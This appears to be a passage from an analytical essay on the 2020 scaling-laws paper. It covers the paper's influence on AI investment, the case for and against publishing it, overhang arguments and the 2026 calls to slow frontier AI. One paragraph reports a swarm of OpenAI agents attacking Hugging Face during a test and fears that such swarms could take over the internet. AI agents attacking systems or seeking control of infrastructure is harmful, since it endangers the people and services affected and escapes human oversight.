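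The paper explains only part of why other companies invested in scaling. Any well-funded company could read in it how to turn compute into lower loss, yet most made only a partial commitment in the nearly three years before ChatGPT's release. The paper let them estimate how much compute a given loss would require, but researchers learned from GPT-3 what that compute would get them, and executives learned from ChatGPT that the public wanted it. ChatGPT's success also depended on RLHF and a convenient chat window, which were unrelated to the 2020 equations.

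### What "scaling" means now

By 2025 people were using "scaling" to mean much more than pretraining larger models on more text. In January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a trade show in Las Vegas that there were now three scaling laws, for pretraining, further training afterwards, and the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. The 2020 paper covers only pretraining. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift of emphasis, from learning during training towards learning while the model is in use.

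Even in pretraining, few developers would now follow the 2020 rule, and many deliberately depart from DeepMind's as well. A model with many users costs more to run than to train, so a smaller model trained for longer can be cheaper overall. In 2024, Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. For the largest model in that family, Meta fitted its own scaling law to small models and extrapolated to a compute budget more than a hundred times GPT-3's. The law predicted a best size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta built a model with 405 billion. This was recognisably the 2020 paper's method, though it led to quite different advice. The paper does not account for everything that companies have since spent on scaling, which also depended on better chips, other people's corrections and, above all,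 paying customers.

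## Did the safety purpose justify publishing and acting on the results?

Other companies used the 2020 results mostly to build larger models, and some people in AI safety blame the researchers for that. These critics share the team's fear of powerful AI, but say that anyone with that fear should have wanted slow progress, to give safety research time to keep up. Instead, the team published a method for speeding up progress and helped train GPT-3, and several members left to start a company that competes with OpenAI. One critic admits to presenting only the case against the team. The three actions should be judged separately, because a good defence of one may not apply to the others.

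### Publishing the laws

Competitors can learn from a scaling law that larger models are worth building and how to train them. The critics accept that the research was scientifically interesting, but point out that nuclear fission was too. That comparison is awkward for Anthropic's founders because one of them has likened AI researchers to the physicists of 1939, when Szilard tried to persuade his fellow physicists to keep their fission results secret.

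The best defence of openness comes from Christiano (2023), who helped invent RLHF and commented on drafts of the scaling-laws paper. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argued that telling people what AI systems can do reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment. He reasoned that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and that governments respond mainly to dangers they know about. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from accelerating AI development.

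He thought that downside was small for several reasons. Some people were already scaling up about as fast as they could, so a few more enthusiasts would make little difference. Researchers who worked with language models already had good intuitions about them, and new information would mostly help outsiders. Progress also depends on talent, hardware, funding and many other things, so no single influence is likely to be huge.

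But Christiano was writing about tests of existing models in 2023, and his reasons fit the 2020 scaling laws less well. Few companies were scaling at full speed in January 2020, so there was more room for publication to speed companies up. The allocation rule was also far more useful to people who trained models than to outsiders. He thought that progress in language models had come mainly from greater scale and efficiency, and the 2020 paper showed how to pursue both. His argument is therefore a good reason to publish the scaling trend but a weaker reason to publish the allocation rule.

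The team could have separated the two to some extent, as OpenAI did in 2023 when its graph of GPT-4's predicted loss hid the amount of compute. But outsiders can't check such a graph properly. DeepMind found the mistake in the 2020 allocation rule because Kaplan and colleagues had published enough detail for others to test it. Until then, the mistake led competitors to waste compute, so by luck publication was less harmful than the critics might fear.

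The benefits were real but slow to reach governments. Kaplan used the laws to warn senators in December 2023, and the European Union added a compute threshold to its AI Act only after ChatGPT had made AI a political issue. Outside researchers benefited sooner; Irpan used the paper to revise his forecast within months.

Anthropic later adopted a stricter rule, saying in its 2023 statement of its views that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It counted research that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on allocation saved compute, so the rule would probably have kept at least that part of their paper private. A company with competitors also has commercial reasons for secrecy, so the rule doesn't prove that the founders regretted publishing, but it does show that they came to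 accept the critics' main premise, that publishing such work can speed up AI.

### OpenAI's own precedents

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew, while sharing more research on safety, policy and standards. The scaling-laws paper belonged partly in both categories, because a competitor could use its recipe and a policymaker could use its forecast, and the charter had no rule for such cases.

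The staged release of GPT-2 was a more practical precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of the model. It then released larger versions in steps, ending with the full model in November. Two months later, it published the scaling-laws paper with all its constants.

OpenAI's decisions to hold back GPT-2 and publish the scaling laws are less inconsistent than they look. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared that people would misuse the model, for instance to write fake news, and the scaling laws could not be used that way. The policy addressed harm done by a model's users and ignored the harm that might come from teaching competitors to build a better one. Nobody involved seems to have described any debate about holding back the scaling laws, so the team may never have seriously considered it.

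Delaying GPT-2's release also achieved little, because OpenAI had described its methods and an outside programmer, Connor Leahy, could use them to train his own version. Equations are even harder to keep secret than a model, because an employee who changes jobs can remember them. If Hao's dates are right, Irving took the argument for scaling to DeepMind before the paper came out. Keeping the paper private might have delayed competitors by months, but probably not years.

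The team could also have shared the results privately with people who would use them to prepare. It did show drafts to Clark and Cotra, who could have used the results for policy work and forecasting without a public paper. But other forecasters and governments would have had to trust a company with an interest in making AI sound important.

### Would it have happened anyway?

A common reply to the critics is that somebody else would soon have done the same work. This is a much more convincing defense of finding the laws than of acting on them.

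Both Baidu's researchers and Rosenfeld's group had already come close to the 2020 paper's results, and a slightly larger study by either group could have produced most of them. Christiano gives a similar example from the following summer, when several people independently discovered, within two months of GPT-3's release, that a language model reasons better if it first writes out its steps. He therefore doubts that the pace of progress depends much on who has an idea first.

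Acting on the scaling laws took money and conviction, and most companies lacked the conviction until ChatGPT came out. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have received a billion dollars for such a technology without explaining exactly what it would look like and what it would be good for. Hao concludes that only OpenAI had the right combination of rich backers, ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

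On the other hand, the largest language models grew more than tenfold in the year before GPT-3. If that growth had continued, another company would have matched GPT-3's size by early 2021, less than a year after OpenAI. But one year is a short trend, and the companies might have stopped when the costs rose. They might also have kept such a model to themselves, whereas OpenAI let outside developers use GPT-3.

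Records from 2019 and 2020 could settle much of this. If Google or Microsoft had approved a model with more than 100 billion parameters before May 2020, that would be good evidence that GPT-3 changed little. An unpublished scaling law from another laboratory would be similar evidence about the paper. Budget requests that cite the paper would suggest that it did have an effect, as would records of managers who refused to pay for a large model and changed their minds after reading it. The closest thing so far is Hao's report that GPT-3 won over DeepMind, but that is evidence of GPT-3's influence, not that of the paper's equations.

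Others might soon have done the same work without OpenAI, but if that had taken them two years, OpenAI's work brought AI forward by two years. Every company in a race can also excuse itself by saying that others would do the work anyway, and the race continues partly because they all believe this. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation affects which uses of a technology make money. If he is right, the people who expected others to build large models in 2020 could have spent more of their effort trying to prevent it. That would not have been easy. Timnit Gebru argued against ever-larger language models while working at Google, and lost her job there in a dispute over a paper on their dangers.

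### Does going faster early leave less time later?

Another defence is that the research did speed up AI, but that this did little harm. If developers put off building large models while chips get cheaper and more plentiful, unused computing capacity builds up, which AI researchers call an overhang. Whoever finally uses it will be able to scale up very suddenly, and the world will have little time to react. On this view, building large models early uses up the easy gains and makes later progress slower.

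In a separate 2023 post on the impact of RLHF research, Christiano wrote that this had been a fairly common motive in OpenAI's early days. He thought the effect had turned out to be real, and guessed that it did more good than all the extra direct work the AI safety community would have done if AI had been progressing more slowly five years earlier.

In his post on sharing information, Christiano gave rough numbers for one kind of progress, improving the programs that use a language model to carry out tasks step by step. Let r be the part of a day that the world gets back later for each day it loses now, and let v be the value of a later day compared with one today. Speeding up does no harm overall if

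r × v ≥ 1

He guessed that r was about 0.5, and that v was about 2 because safety researchers and governments get more done once AI is visibly powerful. The product is about 1, so the speed-up neither helps nor hurts. But he was sympathetic to any value of r from 0, where the whole day is lost, to 0.9, where the world comes out well ahead.

The right value of r for scaling laws depends on how companies respond to them. Christiano thought r was probably positive for better software and for investment in machine learning, but well below zero for more and better chips. In 2020 OpenAI could scale up by using many existing chips on one model, so the overhang argument is plausible for GPT-3. It is much weaker for the boom that followed. Critics point out that when companies want more chips, Nvidia makes more and Microsoft builds more data centres, which makes the next jump easier. Altman has also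 used the overhang argument, but he later sought investment from the United Arab Emirates for new chip factories, which would create more of the capacity he had wanted to use up.

### Forecasts that help to cause what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change the outcome it predicts. If a respected banker predicts that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. A warning can also turn out to be wrong because people heard it and prevented the disaster.

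The scaling laws could have given people who fear powerful AI a reason to prepare for it, but they could also have encouraged investment by helping investors estimate how well a larger model would perform for the money spent. If an investor funds a larger model and it performs as predicted, the laws look more reliable and the next investor is easier to persuade.

The scaling-laws forecast clearly affected the people who made it. Someone who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that, because of the scaling laws, the cost of training leading models would keep going up, so anyone who wanted to start a rival company was "on a clock". The group left quickly and started another company racing to build larger models. GPT-3 and ChatGPT did more than the equations to persuade companies, so an online comment about the founders' recorded conversation gave the equations too much credit when it called this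 perhaps the most dramatic case ever of a forecast affecting the outcome.

A warning can still be worthwhile if it increases preparation by more than it shortens the time for it. Suppose that dangerous AI is 15 years away and a warning brings it three years closer. Safety researchers then have 12 years instead of 15, so they must do 25% more each year to get as much done. If a warning removes t of the T remaining years, yearly effort must grow by a factor of T/(T − t). Few people worked on AI safety in 2020, so a 25% increase was a modest requirement. Losing three years later on would require a much larger increase. With only four years left, researchers would have to do four times as much each year.

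This calculation supports warning people early, but the paper was badly designed for that purpose. It contained no warning, and AI developers could use it immediately.

Secrecy also has dangers. One mathematical model of a technology race calls a race more decisive when each extra unit of investment does more to improve a competitor's chance of winning. In moderately decisive races, competitors take more risks when they can't see one another's capabilities. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. Scaling laws may make a race more decisive, because every competitor learns from them that spending more will reliably produce a better model.

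### Working at the frontier

Anthropic's founders acted on the scaling laws again by building large models of their own, which they said safety research needed. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that this creates "a difficult trade-off", because safety research could speed up dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated models. The company said it trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing it only after public models were nearly as capable.

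Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic thought that its choices would matter little if safety was easy, and that its research could matter a great deal if safety was moderately hard. If safety turned out to be practically impossible, its role would be to prove this and help stop AI development. But it warned that the hardest case might look like the easiest one until very powerful systems exist. That is a serious problem for its strategy, because by the time the company learned it should stop, it would already have helped bring those systems closer.

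Anthropic's early restraint also became harder to maintain. A month after the 2023 statement, TechCrunch reported on an investor presentation in which Anthropic said it planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as any then available. Anthropic would not have needed a model so far ahead if it only wanted to stay close enough to the leaders to study the kind of model they were building.

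### The 2026 calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models, because AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, which was making progress much faster, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

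A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also changed his tone, saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found part of Pachocki's reasoning circular, since his best argument for training smarter models quickly was the need for defences against dangerous AI. Amodei's 2019 case for a large lead over rivals had a similar weakness.

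Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two would be far more useful now. Christiano likewise thinks later time is worth more, and this is a fair answer to critics who treat every lost year as equally harmful. But it also weakens the old argument for GPT-3, because if researchers could have learned so little from the models of 2023, OpenAI could not have done much for safety with a lead over its rivals in 2020.

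At the end of November, Amodei (2026) conceded the critics' main point about leading companies. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company's good example has more influence if it is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the trade-off has been worth it because rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, partly to attract staff. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also leads its rivals to copy its race towards superintelligence, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, so they mainly disagree about how much influence Anthropic would lose by being second.

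#### A change of position?

Commentators disagree about whether Amodei has changed his mind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says his position has hardened. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* presents the September essay as extending Anthropic's existing policies and adding a demand that the industry manage its overall pace.

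Hostile critics mostly see Amodei's and Anthropic's behavior as consistent. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but says Amodei has always asked for regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage, and was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that "none of this is a plot twist" and regards warnings about danger as Anthropic's usual marketing.

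Amodei has changed his position on the pace of AI progress but not on leadership. In 2023, Anthropic said it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for the pace it expected. Amodei now wants to change that pace. But he says his strategy "remains the same today", and he still rejects a pause as neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

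Anthropic's actions are mixed evidence of how much it will give up. In September, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that the company's only unilateral promise was to let others inspect it, and that any real slowdown depended on other people. That was a fair criticism at the time. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

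According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. It also adopted a waiting period before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this period is 14 days, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Some critics want much more than a delay. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

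Hernandez had set aside the idea of a coordinated slowdown in 2020 because it seemed so remote. Six years later his former colleagues were asking for one, and governments were reluctant. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. By the end of November the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and a voluntary White House accord had endorsed steps similar to embedded evaluators. Neither the hotline nor the accord limits how fast a company may improve its models.
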